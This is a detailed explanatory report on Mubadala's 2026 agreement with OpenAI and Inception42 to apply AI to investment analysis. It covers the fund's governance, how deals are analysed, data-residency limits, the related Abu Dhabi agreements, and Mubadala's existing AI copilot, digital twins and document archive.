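# Mubadala's agreement with OpenAI on AI for investment analysis

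## The parties, and what investment analysis involves

On 2 November 2026 Mubadala Investment Company, which the Abu Dhabi government owns, signed an agreement with OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, and Inception42, a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42. The three intend to use AI for investment analysis, which involves finding possible investments, estimating their value and judging their risks. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) reproduces the state news agency's account of the day, when Abu Dhabi organisations also signed three other agreements with OpenAI. The signings coincided with the Abu Dhabi International Petroleum Exhibition and Conference, an annual energy event. The National's *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026) mentions the event as the setting for several AI announcements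 that week.

### Mubadala

Mubadala is a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by a state. The fullest public account of how it is run is its *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2022), which measures the fund against a voluntary code of 24 principles for such funds. Mubadala wrote the assessment itself and some details are out of date, but the outline is still accurate. The government of Abu Dhabi is the only shareholder, and the emirate's ruler appoints the board by decree. The company took its present form in January 2017, when the government placed two older state companies under it, Mubadala Development Company and the International Petroleum Investment Company. The Abu Dhabi Investment Council (ADIC) joined the group in 2018 and still operates independently within it.

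Mubadala is separate from the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), which the same government established in 1976, according to ADIA's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2025). ADIA is much larger, at close to $1 trillion by the industry estimates in Khaleej Times' *Mubadala assets hit $385b as UAE sovereign funds boost global clout*. Mubadala is also separate from L'Imad Holding, the emirate's newest sovereign fund, and from MGX, an AI investment company that Mubadala part-owns.

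At the end of 2025 Mubadala managed $385 billion, 17% more than a year before. It invested $39 billion during the year and received $38 billion in proceeds. Its annualised return was 10.7% over five years and 10.3% over ten. Since 2021 it has published no yearly revenue or net income, so these multi-year returns are the main public measure of how well it picks investments. Any effect of AI on its results will be hard to see from outside, because a better decision in 2027 would only slowly change an average that includes years of older decisions.

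Asia Asset Management's *Abu Dhabi wealth fund Mubadala's assets grow 17% in 2025* (2026) gives the percentage split by asset type. The dollar amounts below are those percentages of the $385 billion total, and the last column describes what analysts generally have to read for each type.

| Type of asset | Share | Approximate value | Usual raw material for analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private equity (stakes in companies, mostly unlisted) | 42% | $162 billion | The company's internal accounts and contracts |
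| Public markets (listed shares and bonds) | 20% | $77 billion | Published accounts, market prices |
| Real estate and infrastructure | 17% | $65 billion | Leases, concessions, demand forecasts |
| Alternatives | 16% | $62 billion | Varies; often a fund manager's reports and record |
| Credit (lending) | 5% | $19 billion | Loan agreements, the borrower's accounts |

The article lists property and infrastructure together, without separate figures, and does not define "alternatives". North America accounts for 44% of the assets, the UAE for 24%, Europe for 15% and Asia Pacific for 13%.

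Only about a fifth of the portfolio is in assets that an analyst can start studying from public documents and a daily price. For much of the rest, the important papers are confidential, and somebody has to obtain them before a person or machine can analyse them. ADIC placed $19 billion with outside fund managers in 2025, which is about half of everything Mubadala invested that year if the group total includes it, as seems likely. When a fund invests through a manager, its analysts study the manager's record, fees and team, and leave the study of the companies to others.

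### How a proposal reaches the investment committee

Proposals start in Mubadala's investment divisions, which it calls platforms. *Mubadala Investment Company* (2026), a profile of the fund by Universal Asset Owners, lists four current platforms: UAE Investments, Private Equity, Credit and Special Situations, and Real Assets. A platform finds a deal, develops it and recommends it. The deal cannot go ahead until a committee approves it, and an internal document, the delegation of authority, determines which committee must do so.

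The Investment and Business Planning Committee can give final approval to smaller proposals. An executive biography in Mubadala Capital's *A partner of choice* describes this committee as approving deals "within a certain financial threshold", but gives no figure. Every major purchase or sale goes to the Investment Committee, which the group's chief executive heads. Mubadala writes in its self-assessment that this committee "approves or endorses" such deals. The word "endorses" suggests that some then go to the board or its executive committee, though Mubadala does not describe that step. The Investment Committee also takes guidance from corporate units that have no deals of their own to promote. Mubadala's corporate units include legal, finance, and strategy and risk.

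Universal Asset Owners lists twelve people on the committee as of September 2026. Five of them run the four platforms (Private Equity has two heads) and a sixth runs ADIC, so half of the committee lead the parts of the group that invest the money. The other half includes the chief financial officer, the chief legal officer and the chief strategy and risk officer. This arrangement is common among large investors, as is its weakness that the team that wants a deal also writes most of what the committee reads about it. AI could help a platform write a more persuasive proposal faster, or it could help the risk staff find flaws in the proposal. The announcement leaves open which of these uses the parties have in mind.

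### G42, Inception42 and OpenAI

G42, whose investors include Mubadala, is an Abu Dhabi group that builds data centres and sells AI and cloud services to governments and companies. OpenAI, a San Francisco company run by Sam Altman, develops the GPT series of models. It uses them in ChatGPT and sells access to them.

Gulf News and Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, both identify Inception42 as a G42 subsidiary, but neither gives a founding date. G42 also has an older company called Inception, which worked with a university and a chip maker to release Jais, an Arabic and English language model, in 2023. Inception42 may be Inception under a new name, or Inception merged with something else, but neither account of the signing confirms this. The name is weak evidence because G42 also uses 42 in the names of other companies, such as its cloud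 business Core42.

Inception42 signed a separate five-year agreement with OpenAI on the same day, under which OpenAI supplies models and engineers while Inception42 contributes "applied AI capabilities" and consulting. Inception42 would go into a large organisation, learn how it works and fit the models to its files and procedures. It probably has the same job at Mubadala, though this is inferred from the five-year agreement.

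### The life of one investment

The stages are much the same at any large investor in private companies. To illustrate them, suppose a medicine-packaging company is for sale, and a fund like Mubadala might buy 30% of it alongside a buyout firm that buys the rest.

The fund first has to hear about the sale, a step called sourcing. Banks send out descriptions of companies for sale, staff follow industries for years, and partners call. Partners seem to matter a great deal, judging by the 2025 deals that Mubadala chose to publicise. It bought into the school operator Nord Anglia Education alongside the investment firm EQT, into the energy-services company Techem alongside three other investors, and took 30% of Loscam, a supplier of reusable pallets, with another three. Software that searches company data can find promising companies, but it cannot get the fund invited to join a group of buyers,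 and such invitations may be scarcer.

A fund rejects most candidates at screening, a quick check against its own limits. An analyst checks whether the company is big enough to justify the work and whether the fund already owns too much in the same industry or country. This may take a few hours, with little more than a sales brochure and public information. If a bad company gets through, later stages will probably catch it, but nobody goes back to check a good company that the fund rejected, so the fund seldom learns what it missed.

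If the packaging firm is still under consideration, due diligence begins. The seller opens a data room, an online archive that may hold thousands of contracts, accounts, tax filings, permits and legal letters, and the buyers' staff, lawyers and accountants go through it. They check that the profits are real and likely to recur, and they look for obligations missing from the brochure. Say they find a one-sentence clause that lets a customer providing 30% of sales end its contract if the firm changes hands. In the next stage, they estimate how much that clause affects the firm's value.

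Valuation turns the findings into a price. The basic idea is that a business is worth the cash it will produce, with later cash counting for less, since money in hand today could earn a return elsewhere. If the firm will produce cash *C* next year, if that cash then grows at a rate *g* for ever, and if the investor requires a yearly return *r* that is higher than *g*, the value is

$$V = \frac{C}{1+r} + \frac{C(1+g)}{(1+r)^2} + \frac{C(1+g)^2}{(1+r)^3} + \dots = \frac{C}{r-g}$$

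With $40 million of cash next year, 3% growth and a required return of 10%, the firm is worth $40 million / 0.07, or about $571 million. If growth is 4% instead, the value rises to $667 million. If growth stays at 3% but the required return is 11%, it falls to $500 million. If the large customer leaves and cash falls in proportion, to $28 million, the firm is worth $400 million, so that one clause in the data room makes a difference of $171 million. In real valuations, analysts forecast several years line by line and compare the result with the prices of similar companies, but the results are sensitive in the same way. Spreadsheets have done the arithmetic for decades. The skill lies in choosing the growth rate, which takes judgement about the future, and in finding the clause, which takes careful reading.

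The deal team then writes a paper for the investment committee, setting out the price, the reasons to buy, the main risks and the expected return. The committee can approve the deal, reject it, or send the team back to negotiate a lower price or do more work. Its members will have read the paper but almost none of the documents in the data room, so they depend on the team's choice of what to include.

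Monitoring continues for years after the purchase. The self-assessment describes monthly reports on each asset's cash, profit and returns, quarterly measurement of performance against benchmarks, and a five-year business plan that Mubadala redoes annually. A separate Valuation Committee decides what each holding is currently worth. If the company is unlisted, there is no market price to check that estimate against until somebody buys the stake.

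The last stage is the sale. In 2025 Mubadala sold 24% of Arcadia Consumer Healthcare after a four-year partnership during which the company's revenue tripled. Mubadala did not publish the return in its results release, and it can't be worked out from revenue growth alone because it depends on the prices paid and received. Investors usually express the return as an internal rate of return (IRR), the yearly growth rate that links the money put in to the money taken out. If the fund in the example pays $170 million for its share of the packaging firm and sells it for $255 million four years later, with no dividends in between, the IRR is the fourth root of 1.5, minus one, or 10.7%. This happens to equal Mubadala's reported five-year figure. If the fund sells at the same price after six years instead, the IRR falls to 7.0%.

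An investor waits four years or more to find out whether an analysis was good, and even then luck, interest rates and the company's managers have also affected the result. This slow, noisy feedback makes it hard to tell good analysts from bad ones, whether they are human or AI.

### Language models, agents and inference

The GPT models that OpenAI sells are language models, which are AI systems that can read and write text, code and figures. They are trained on large amounts of text. Training first adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in a passage, and further rounds reward useful answers and correct solutions. This gives the model a good deal of information about accounting, contract law and most industries. The packaging firm's customer contract was never public, so the model can use it only if somebody supplies it.

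An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search, databases and spreadsheets. The model receives a task and a list of tools, then writes a request, for instance to search the data room for contracts that mention a change of ownership. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model uses them to write its next request, perhaps to open one contract or put a figure in a spreadsheet, and the process repeats until it produces an answer. Because each step builds on the ones before, a figure that the agent misreads early on can end up in the final valuation with nothing to mark it as wrong.

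Inference is running a trained model to get an answer. Unlike training, which happens before a customer uses the model, inference happens, and costs money, at every step of every task, so an agent that reads a whole data room needs a lot of it. An investor also has reason to care where inference runs, because the documents have to be sent there, and a seller who opens a data room normally makes buyers sign an agreement about who may see its contents. In the Abu Dhabi government's own project with OpenAI, Gulf News reports, the computation runs on GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, in data centres inside the UAE.

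## What the announcement says, and the other three agreements

Almost everything public about the content of the Mubadala agreement is in one 33-word sentence. The Abu Dhabi Media Office, the emirate's press office, published it in a longer announcement on 2 November, and Gulf News carries the English text. The three parties agreed to apply "advanced AI capabilities" to "investment analysis, opportunity identification and risk assessment". The stated aims are "more informed investment decisions and long-term value creation".

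Opportunity identification corresponds to sourcing and probably to screening. Risk assessment could happen during due diligence before a purchase or while the fund monitors what it already owns. Investment analysis is broad enough to cover both, as well as valuation, so the three items describe a general field of work more than separate jobs. Outsiders could later check whether the parties had kept a narrower promise, such as having AI read every contract in a data room. The two aims are no easier to check than the three items, because neither has a target or a date.

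The Arabic text differs a little. Al Bayan's *خالد بن محمد بن زايد يلتقي سام ألتمان* (2026) says the parties intend to use AI to analyse investments and spot opportunities and risks. Spotting a risk is only part of assessing it. In the example of the packaging company, spotting the risk means finding the clause that lets the big customer leave, while assessing it also means working out how much less the firm would then be worth. The Arabic aims are more efficient investment decisions (the word, *kafa'a*, can also mean competence) and sustainable economic value. Efficiency might just mean that the investment committee gets its papers sooner, which Mubadala could measure within months. These differences are weak evidence of what the contract says, because the two versions would probably match more closely if the press officers had copied from it.

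None of the three parties appears to have published a separate statement about the agreement, although ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, issued a press release about its own. Altman gave one quotation for all four agreements, which praised Abu Dhabi's adoption of AI and did not mention Mubadala or investing. Reporters added little about Mubadala's agreement. Stanciuc gives it two sentences, and the headline of The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) does not mention investment.

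### What the text leaves out

Announcements of this kind usually give few details, and a detail missing from the press text may well be in the contract. Still, some omissions stand out because the press office gave the same detail for another of the four agreements.

The agreement between Inception42 and OpenAI runs for five years, but the announcement gives no term for Mubadala's, which could be anything from a trial of a few months to a ten-year contract. The announcement also doesn't specify which models Mubadala will use. It says ADNOC will use OpenAI's GPT models, and Mubadala probably will too, since its agreement is also with OpenAI. It is unclear which generation that would be, or whether staff would get a chat tool that answers their questions or agents that work through files on their own.

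The system's capabilities probably depend most on which data it can access. If it could use only public sources, it would have little information about Mubadala's unlisted holdings. Mubadala could instead give it access to old investment papers, including proposals that its committees rejected and the results of those they approved. Few outsiders have such records, which makes them both useful and sensitive. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI or Inception42 will see these files, or whether either company may keep what it learns from them.

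The announcement gives no price. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) mentions reports that funds in the region were discussing a share in a possible $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI.

The announcement contains no promise by Mubadala not to use a rival's models for this work, and no promise by OpenAI and Inception42 not to build the same system for another fund. The second promise would be worth more to an investor, because a tool that points every large fund to the same companies would mainly raise the price of those companies.

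The announcement also gives no start date, and in a loose sense the work may have started long before the signing. OpenAI was not a new supplier when the parties signed. The National (2025) reported that in November 2025 OpenAI already counted Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi Investment Council among the organisations in the UAE that used its technology, though this could have meant anything from a few ChatGPT accounts to software built into the investment process.

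Finally, the announcement does not say who answers for decisions. The word "supporting", which introduces the aims in the English text, suggests that the AI would advise and people would decide. Mubadala's own rules also require a committee to approve each deal, and nothing in the announcement changes them. But the committee relies on the deal team's paper. Suppose an agent misses the customer's clause, the team's paper leaves it out and the committee approves the purchase. The fault might lie with the team for not checking, with Inception42 if it fitted the model badly to the files, or with OpenAI for the model itself. Commercial contracts usually allocate this sort of liability, and that part of the Mubadala agreement would show how far the parties trust the system.

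### The energy and government agreements

ADNOC's agreement is the most fully described of the four. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*, OpenAI's models will work with ADNOC's industrial data, first to plan oil and gas field development. ADNOC forecasts that the system will produce a complete plan in hours instead of the months people now take. Later, agents would analyse supply, demand, prices and profit margins before the crude leaves the ground. The companies have not disclosed the deal's value or a rollout date. B.T.'s *Arabisk olieselskab indgår aftale med OpenAI* (2026), a Danish agency report that draws on ADNOC's press release, adds that the tools will estimate the consequences of operating decisions and assess opportunities from production to trading. They will work alongside ADNOC's existing EnergyAI system.

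A field development plan is much like an investment analysis. Planners estimate how much oil a field will yield, what it will cost to extract and what it will sell for, and the company then commits money for decades based on those estimates. The official text lists investment among the ADNOC decisions that the AI should help to connect. The ADNOC agreement is therefore the nearest published guide to what the same suppliers might do for Mubadala. It is an imperfect guide because ADNOC has years of data from its own fields, while Mubadala often depends on whatever a seller chooses to put in a data room.

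ADNOC will also use OpenAI Frontier, a platform launched in February 2026 for building and managing AI agents. The sentence on Mubadala does not mention Frontier, and the two agreements' shared supplier and signing date are not enough to conclude that Mubadala will use it too.

The Abu Dhabi government's project, the Machine-Readable Government initiative, is the furthest along. Officials convert a defined set of policies and regulations into a form that software can process. An AI system then checks permit and certificate applications against those rules and cites the rule behind each assessment. Officials oversee the process and remain accountable for the final decision. The Department of Government Enablement runs the project, and the first pilot is already in use for food imports at the Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority. As a hypothetical example, if a rule requires a health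 certificate for imported meat and the importer's papers don't include one, the system would report that it is missing and cite the rule. An official would then refuse the shipment or ask for the document.

Checking of this kind suits AI better than investment decisions do, because there is a written rule to check against. No regulation determines whether Mubadala should buy 30% of a packaging company. An investor could still make its figures traceable by requiring each one in a committee paper to link to its source page. The parties have not announced anything like this for Mubadala.

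The government project also shows that work can begin well before a signing ceremony. Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, cites a senior official as saying that the partnership started early in 2026, with the aim of cutting processing times from days to minutes. The pilot was already running by the ceremony in November. Mubadala's project could likewise be well under way, or it could still be only a plan.

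The table compares the four agreements, using the official text and Stanciuc's report on ADNOC. "Not stated" means that neither source gives the detail.

| | ADNOC | Abu Dhabi government | Mubadala | Inception42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | ADNOC, G42 (through Inception42), OpenAI | Abu Dhabi government, OpenAI | Mubadala, Inception42, OpenAI | Inception42, OpenAI |
| Purpose | Connect operating, investment and commercial decisions, starting with field planning | Help officials check permit and certificate applications against the rules | Analyse investments, find opportunities, assess risks | Spread the use of OpenAI's models in government, companies and education |
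| Duration | Multi-year | Not stated | Not stated | Five years |
| Stage reached | Signed; no rollout date | Pilot in use on food imports | Signed | Signed |
| Place of computing | In the UAE, on infrastructure from G42 | In UAE data centres, through OpenAI's local service | Not stated | Not stated |
| Human oversight | Human experts oversee major decisions | Officials oversee the system and answer for final decisions | Not stated | Not stated |

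The missing information on oversight and computing matters less for Inception42's agreement, which is about selling services to many customers with their own requirements. Mubadala, like ADNOC and the government, is a single customer with a particular use in mind.

### What running a model inside the UAE secures

OpenAI's data residency lets organisations choose the country or region where their files, conversations and other content are stored. With inference residency, OpenAI also runs the model on that content using GPUs in the same place. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* dates the start of data residency in the UAE to November 2025. OpenAI later added inference residency, which made the UAE the first market in the Middle East and North Africa to have both. The government project uses this service.

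Less stays in the country than the names might suggest. The limits are set out in a help page, OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*. Suppose a Mubadala analyst with such an account uploads the packaging firm's customer contract as a PDF:

1. OpenAI stores the file in the UAE.
2. Ordinary processors extract the text from the PDF. This step may take place in another country, and OpenAI deletes any temporary copy there once it no longer needs it.
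3. GPUs in the UAE run the model on the extracted text.
4. If the model searches the web or calls on another company's software, the information in that request goes to the outside provider, under the provider's own terms.
5. OpenAI stores the answer in the UAE. Billing details and records of logins may be elsewhere.

The extraction step is awkward for an investor because data rooms consist largely of PDF and Word files, and whichever computer extracts the text from a contract handles the whole document. OpenAI says that not all processing stays in the region, and it invites customers who need stricter controls to discuss its plans for them.

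Customers who choose the UAE also get fewer features. ChatGPT accounts with UAE inference can use the GPT-5.6 models but not OpenAI's workspace agents. These restrictions change over time, and an earlier version of OpenAI's help page listed only GPT-5.2 for the UAE. They apply to the standard ChatGPT service for enterprises and universities, but a big customer may be able to negotiate different terms. ADNOC presumably has, because it plans to run agents on computing inside the country.

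Running a model locally helps an organisation follow rules against sending data abroad, and it puts the GPUs within reach of UAE courts and regulators. But OpenAI, an American company, still operates the model. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid legal order can require American providers to hand over data they control, even if the servers are in another country. Running the model locally also doesn't satisfy a seller's confidentiality agreement if the agreement limits who may see the documents.

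For these reasons, in-country computing may be worth less to Mubadala than to the government. A food authority works mostly with papers that importers have submitted to it in Abu Dhabi. Most of Mubadala's assets are abroad, so many of the documents it studies come from America or Europe, where a seller might prefer to keep them. This could explain why the announcement gives no location for Mubadala's computing. It is just as possible that the writer had room for only one sentence and left the location out.

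Much of the UAE's future capacity for this work should come from Stargate UAE, a data centre that the partners announced in May 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes it as the first international site of Stargate, the company's programme of very large data centres, and says OpenAI coordinated the project with the US government. The official Emirati account, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), puts the planned size at 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42 builds the site, OpenAI and the American software company Oracle operate it, and Nvidia supplies the chips. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to start up in 2026.

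According to Stanciuc, G42 was still building the data centre in November 2026, though the first part may already have been running. The official text places the government project's computation in "UAE data centres" without naming one. No published source connects Stargate to the Mubadala agreement. Even if Mubadala's analysis ran there, it would use only a tiny part of a site that size.

### The signing and ADIPEC

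News coverage has linked all four agreements to ADIPEC, the petroleum conference. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Must Retain Control as OpenAI Expands UAE AI Deals* (2026), for instance, reports that Abu Dhabi announced them there. The dates fit, since *Energy security, AI and supply deals take centre stage* (Rahman, 2026) describes a four-day event that ended on Thursday 5 November, so it opened on Monday the 2nd, the day of the signings. Altman certainly attended, since he spoke at the opening ceremony in a conversation with the editor of The National.

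The official account links the signings to a meeting instead. Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, met Altman to discuss cooperation on AI and then witnessed the signing of the four agreements. Neither the English nor the Arabic text mentions ADIPEC or names a venue. Al Bayan published the Arabic version at 9 a.m. that day and described the signings in the past tense, so either they took place very early in the day or the press office had prepared its text in advance.

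EconoTimes' *ADNOC Signs OpenAI Frontier Deal With G42, Gulf News Reports* (2026) does place a signing at the conference, citing Gulf News as reporting that ADNOC signed at ADIPEC. This is plausible for an oil company at an oil conference, but it is second-hand. Stanciuc, who also relies on another outlet, writes that the crown prince witnessed the ADNOC signing after his meeting with Altman. The accounts could both be right if the meeting was at the conference venue, or if ADNOC held a second ceremony there for publicity, but no source confirms either possibility.

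No report, even second-hand, places a Mubadala signing at the venue. The caption in The National places the announcements only in the week when Abu Dhabi was hosting the conference. Abu Dhabi announced the Mubadala agreement on the day ADIPEC opened, but "announced at ADIPEC" goes further than these sources support. It would also suggest that the agreement concerns energy, which the official sentence does not mention.

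### Whether the five-year agreement governs the others

The four agreements, all with OpenAI and all announced the same morning, could be parts of one larger deal. Companies often sign a framework agreement, which fixes general terms such as prices, liability and data handling, and then write shorter contracts for individual customers that refer back to it. If there is a framework agreement here, it is most likely the five-year agreement between Inception42 and OpenAI. It covers government, enterprise and education, and under it the two companies will build products "for large UAE organisations", a description that fits both ADNOC and Mubadala. Inception42 is also involved in the ADNOC and Mubadala agreements.

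Other details suggest that the five-year agreement is not a framework. The announcement lists it last, introducing it with "In addition". Inception42 is not a named party to the government project, which was under way months before the five-year agreement was signed. No source settles the question, so it would be a mistake to assume that Mubadala's agreement, which has no stated duration, lasts five years, or that its data terms match those of Inception42's other customers.

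The Mubadala agreement may also have grown out of an earlier link between Mubadala and G42. In 2026, Solutions+, a Mubadala company, formed a partnership with Inception, the older G42 company, to bring AI into everyday use across the Mubadala group and the wider Gulf. Channel Post MEA's *Solutions+ and Inception to Scale Enterprise AI Implementation across the GCC* (2026) reports that the two companies announced it at Make it in the Emirates, an industrial event, and wanted to get organisations past pilot projects. The G42 company still used the name Inception then, so if Inception42 is the same business, the new name is recent. In that case, Mubadala may simply have extended its existing arrangement with Inception, adding OpenAI as the model supplier.

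## What Mubadala and other large investors report from using AI

Mubadala had been using AI in its investment work for almost two years when it signed with OpenAI. Its executives have described this use mostly at conferences, with hardly any figures. Their accounts are still useful as a baseline, because much of what the agreement covers is work the fund already used software for.

### The committee's AI member

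In December 2024 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Mubadala's group chief executive, gave his staff until 1 January 2025 to add an AI member to the investment committee, according to Kamel in *Mubadala to have an AI member on its investment committee in 2025*. The AI would help with due diligence and analysis and offer a perspective on every decision, as a "consultative co-pilot" that was "not in decision-making for the time being". Al Mubarak also said Mubadala had spent the past year developing its "Mubadala DNA". He didn't explain the phrase, which could mean old deal papers, the fund's investment criteria or both.

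A tool without a vote is closer to an adviser who attends every meeting than to a "member". The words "for the time being" allow for a larger role later, but nothing Mubadala has published since suggests that the AI has gained a vote.

The copilot was in use by July 2025. The Circuit's *Mubadala's Khaldoon Al Mubarak touts fund's 'AI copilot' at conference in Pittsburgh* quotes Al Mubarak as saying that committee members and the teams who come in to pitch both question it directly. The article calls these teams external, but that is unclear from Al Mubarak's own words. He may have meant Mubadala's staff, since its platforms bring deals to the committee. If outsiders can question the copilot, they might learn what worries the fund before they negotiate a price with it.

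He also spoke of "almost one year of implementation", which would put the start in the summer or autumn of 2024, before he announced the deadline. He said the copilot's ability was growing "in a way that is phenomenal", but he gave no example of a deal that the committee rejected or repriced because of something the copilot found. Such an example would have been stronger evidence than his description.

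### Digital twins and a contrarian

Al Mubarak described three further systems at the Milken Institute's next Abu Dhabi summit, in late 2025, and Entrepreneur Middle East's *UAE Accelerates AI Strategy with Major Economic Ramifications* quotes him. The first is MAIA, a "proprietary" platform for "investment intelligence and operational efficiency". "Proprietary" means Mubadala owns the platform, but it may still run on another company's language model, as most corporate AI tools do. Al Mubarak didn't name a model.

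He then mentioned "digital twins" of the committee's members, which imitate how they think and the questions they would ask. An obvious use is to rehearse a proposal. The team proposing to buy 30% of the packaging company could show the twins its draft paper a week before the meeting, learn that one member always asks about dependence on big customers, and check the data room again. That would save the committee a wasted meeting, and the team might find the clause that lets the customer leave.

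Rehearsal also has a drawback, because a twin can only imitate the kinds of questions that the person it is modelled on has asked before, so it will share that person's blind spots. A team that has practised against it may arrive with polished answers to the expected questions and no better understanding of the company. Mubadala could easily test the twins by recording their questions before each meeting and comparing them with what the members go on to ask. It hasn't published any such comparison.

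At the time of the summit, Mubadala was still building the third system, an AI agent that argues the contrary case. Of everything Al Mubarak has described, this agent is the most relevant to the weakness in how Mubadala approves deals, which is that the team that wants a deal writes most of what the committee reads about it. If the agent sees only the team's paper, it can challenge the growth forecast but can't find a clause the team left out. It would need access to the data room to do that, and ideally the risk staff would oversee it.

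### Screening, monitoring and scarce computing

Aidan Millar, Mubadala's head of AI enablement, gave the most concrete account at Abu Dhabi Finance Week in December 2025. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala says needs more compute to power AI push* (2025) describes the fund as increasingly relying on AI to screen deals, make investment decisions and monitor assets. "Make investment decisions" goes further than Al Mubarak's description of a copilot that only advises. Because the phrase is the reporter's summary, "help make" is the safer reading.

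These uses overlap heavily with the three tasks in the Mubadala agreement, and the copilot was already analysing proposals, so the agreement probably extends or replaces existing systems. It could bring better models, more engineers, or a proper contract for work staff were already doing with ChatGPT accounts.

Mubadala also sells an AI corporate governance monitor that it developed with Inception, the older G42 company. By December 2025 it had sold a white-label version, which buyers can put their own name on, to three other companies. Semafor does not describe how the monitor works, but it may resemble a tool that IHC, Abu Dhabi's largest listed company, developed with G42 to analyse board discussions as they happen. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi boardrooms more open to AI oversight than Fortune 100* (2025) compares the two. Three sales are few, but they show, as a speech cannot, that other companies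 thought the product worth paying for. Semafor doesn't name the buyers, however, and the sales count for less if the buyers belong to the same circle of Abu Dhabi state companies.

Millar said Mubadala did not have enough computing power inside the UAE, which it needs for compliance reasons. Asked how urgent this was, he said, "We needed it yesterday". A year earlier, Al Mubarak had promised that AI would be "fully ingrained" in everything Mubadala did by the end of 2025. An executive has little to gain from admitting a shortage on stage, so Millar's remark deserves more trust than the general praise around it.

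Millar's comments also bear on where the work under the Mubadala agreement might run. They suggest that even a fund with mostly foreign assets may need local computing, although he did not specify which rules he meant or which documents they cover. He also expected Mubadala to be among the first users of the Stargate UAE data centre. Because he said so eleven months before the signing, this doesn't show that the agreement depends on Stargate, but it makes it more likely that the work will run locally than the official announcement alone would suggest.

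### The Super Brain

Mubadala's next system, which it calls the Super Brain and plans to introduce in 2027, is a searchable store of its own deal documents. *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala develops AI 'Super Brain' to boost decision making* (Cabral, 2026) puts its size at more than 600,000 documents in the summary and more than 500,000 in a photo caption. The higher figure is probably the current one, and the caption may use an earlier count or a rounded-down number. "More than 500,000" is the safe figure because it is true in either case.

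Either figure is far more than a team could read. At five minutes a document, 600,000 documents would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 30 working years. If the packaging company came up for sale, an analyst might want to know what Mubadala concluded the last time it looked at a business with one dominant customer. The answer may now depend on whether somebody remembers the deal. With a working search system, the analyst could type the question and get the relevant passages, including those from deals another platform handled years ago.

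The value of such a store depends heavily on whether it includes deals the fund did not complete. If it covers mostly completed purchases, the fund will learn little from it about the good companies it turned away. Sellers also often make buyers agree to return or destroy data-room files if a sale falls through, or to use them only for that transaction. Mubadala would have to work out which of its old papers it may reuse, and that could take longer than building the search tool.

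It is unconfirmed whether the Super Brain runs on OpenAI's models or is connected to the Mubadala agreement. A connection is plausible because news of the Super Brain came five weeks after the signing, and a large archive of past deals is what OpenAI's models would need to be useful to an investor. But Mubadala had its own AI platform before the agreement, and several companies' models can search documents, so the evidence is too weak to conclude that the two are connected.

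### (In)Alpha and Inception's links with Mubadala

Inception has its own product for investors, called (In)Alpha. In finance, alpha is the part of a return that comes from skill, over and above what the market as a whole delivered. Zawya's *Inception to showcase next generation AI products*, a company announcement from April 2026, calls it an "investment decision-making product". The best description of its scope comes from the consultancy Bain & Company (2025), which announced a partnership with Inception to sell it. (In)Alpha covers four jobs:

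- finding and screening possible investments
- due diligence
- support for the investment committee
- monitoring after the purchase

That covers nearly every stage of an investment except valuation and the final sale. It also closely matches the official sentence on the Mubadala agreement. If Inception42 already had such a product, adapting it to OpenAI's models and Mubadala's files would be far less work than building a new one.

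Inception42 looks more and more like Inception under a new name. Ashish Koshy was chief executive of Inception when he signed the partnerships with Bain in October 2025 and with the Mubadala company Solutions+ in May 2026. In November 2026, نوفل (2026) interviewed him as chief executive of Inception42 for CNN's Arabic business site, in *الرئيس التنفيذي لـ«إنسبشن 42»: تجربة الإمارات في الذكاء الاصطناعي تعطي دروساً لدول*. A merger with another G42 company would also explain his change of title, but either way the people who run Inception42 know (In)Alpha well.

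The same interview also offers evidence on whether the five-year agreement between Inception42 and OpenAI governs the other agreements. It presents ADNOC's energy deal as part of that broader partnership, which makes it more likely that the five-year agreement governs that deal. The evidence for Mubadala is weaker and only suggestive. Koshy mentions, alongside the five-year plan, that the two companies have also announced a cooperation in investment, but he doesn't say that it falls under the plan. They will bring in further sectors "step by step".

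(In)Alpha has several other links to Mubadala. Bain wrote a white paper on AI in investment funds, *Alpha Intelligence*, with Mubadala and MGX some months before it began to sell (In)Alpha. The similar names may mean nothing, since alpha is a common word among investors. Channel Post MEA reports that under the May 2026 partnership, Solutions+ became the main channel for delivering Inception's products across the Mubadala group, and that the two companies planned ready-made connections to the Oracle business software that such organisations use. Neither Bain nor Channel Post MEA says that Mubadala uses (In)Alpha. The fund could already be a customer, or it could equally have built MAIA because it didn't want a product that others can buy.

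Other investors can also buy (In)Alpha. *Abu Dhabi's Inception releases Agentic AI products for Microsoft* (Shyam, 2025) lists it among seven Inception products that went on sale in Microsoft's online marketplace for business software in September 2025. If the agreement's system is a version of (In)Alpha, a rival fund could get much of the same software, and Mubadala's advantage would have to come from its own documents and how well its staff use the tool.

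### Norway's fund

Mubadala's executives have given almost no figures for how much AI saves. The most detailed published account comes from Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's $2.1 trillion sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world. It has about 680 employees and owns shares in roughly 7,000 companies. Its main AI supplier appears to be Anthropic, an American rival of OpenAI. Reuters reported in *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026) that around half the staff write their own tools with Claude, Anthropic's language model.

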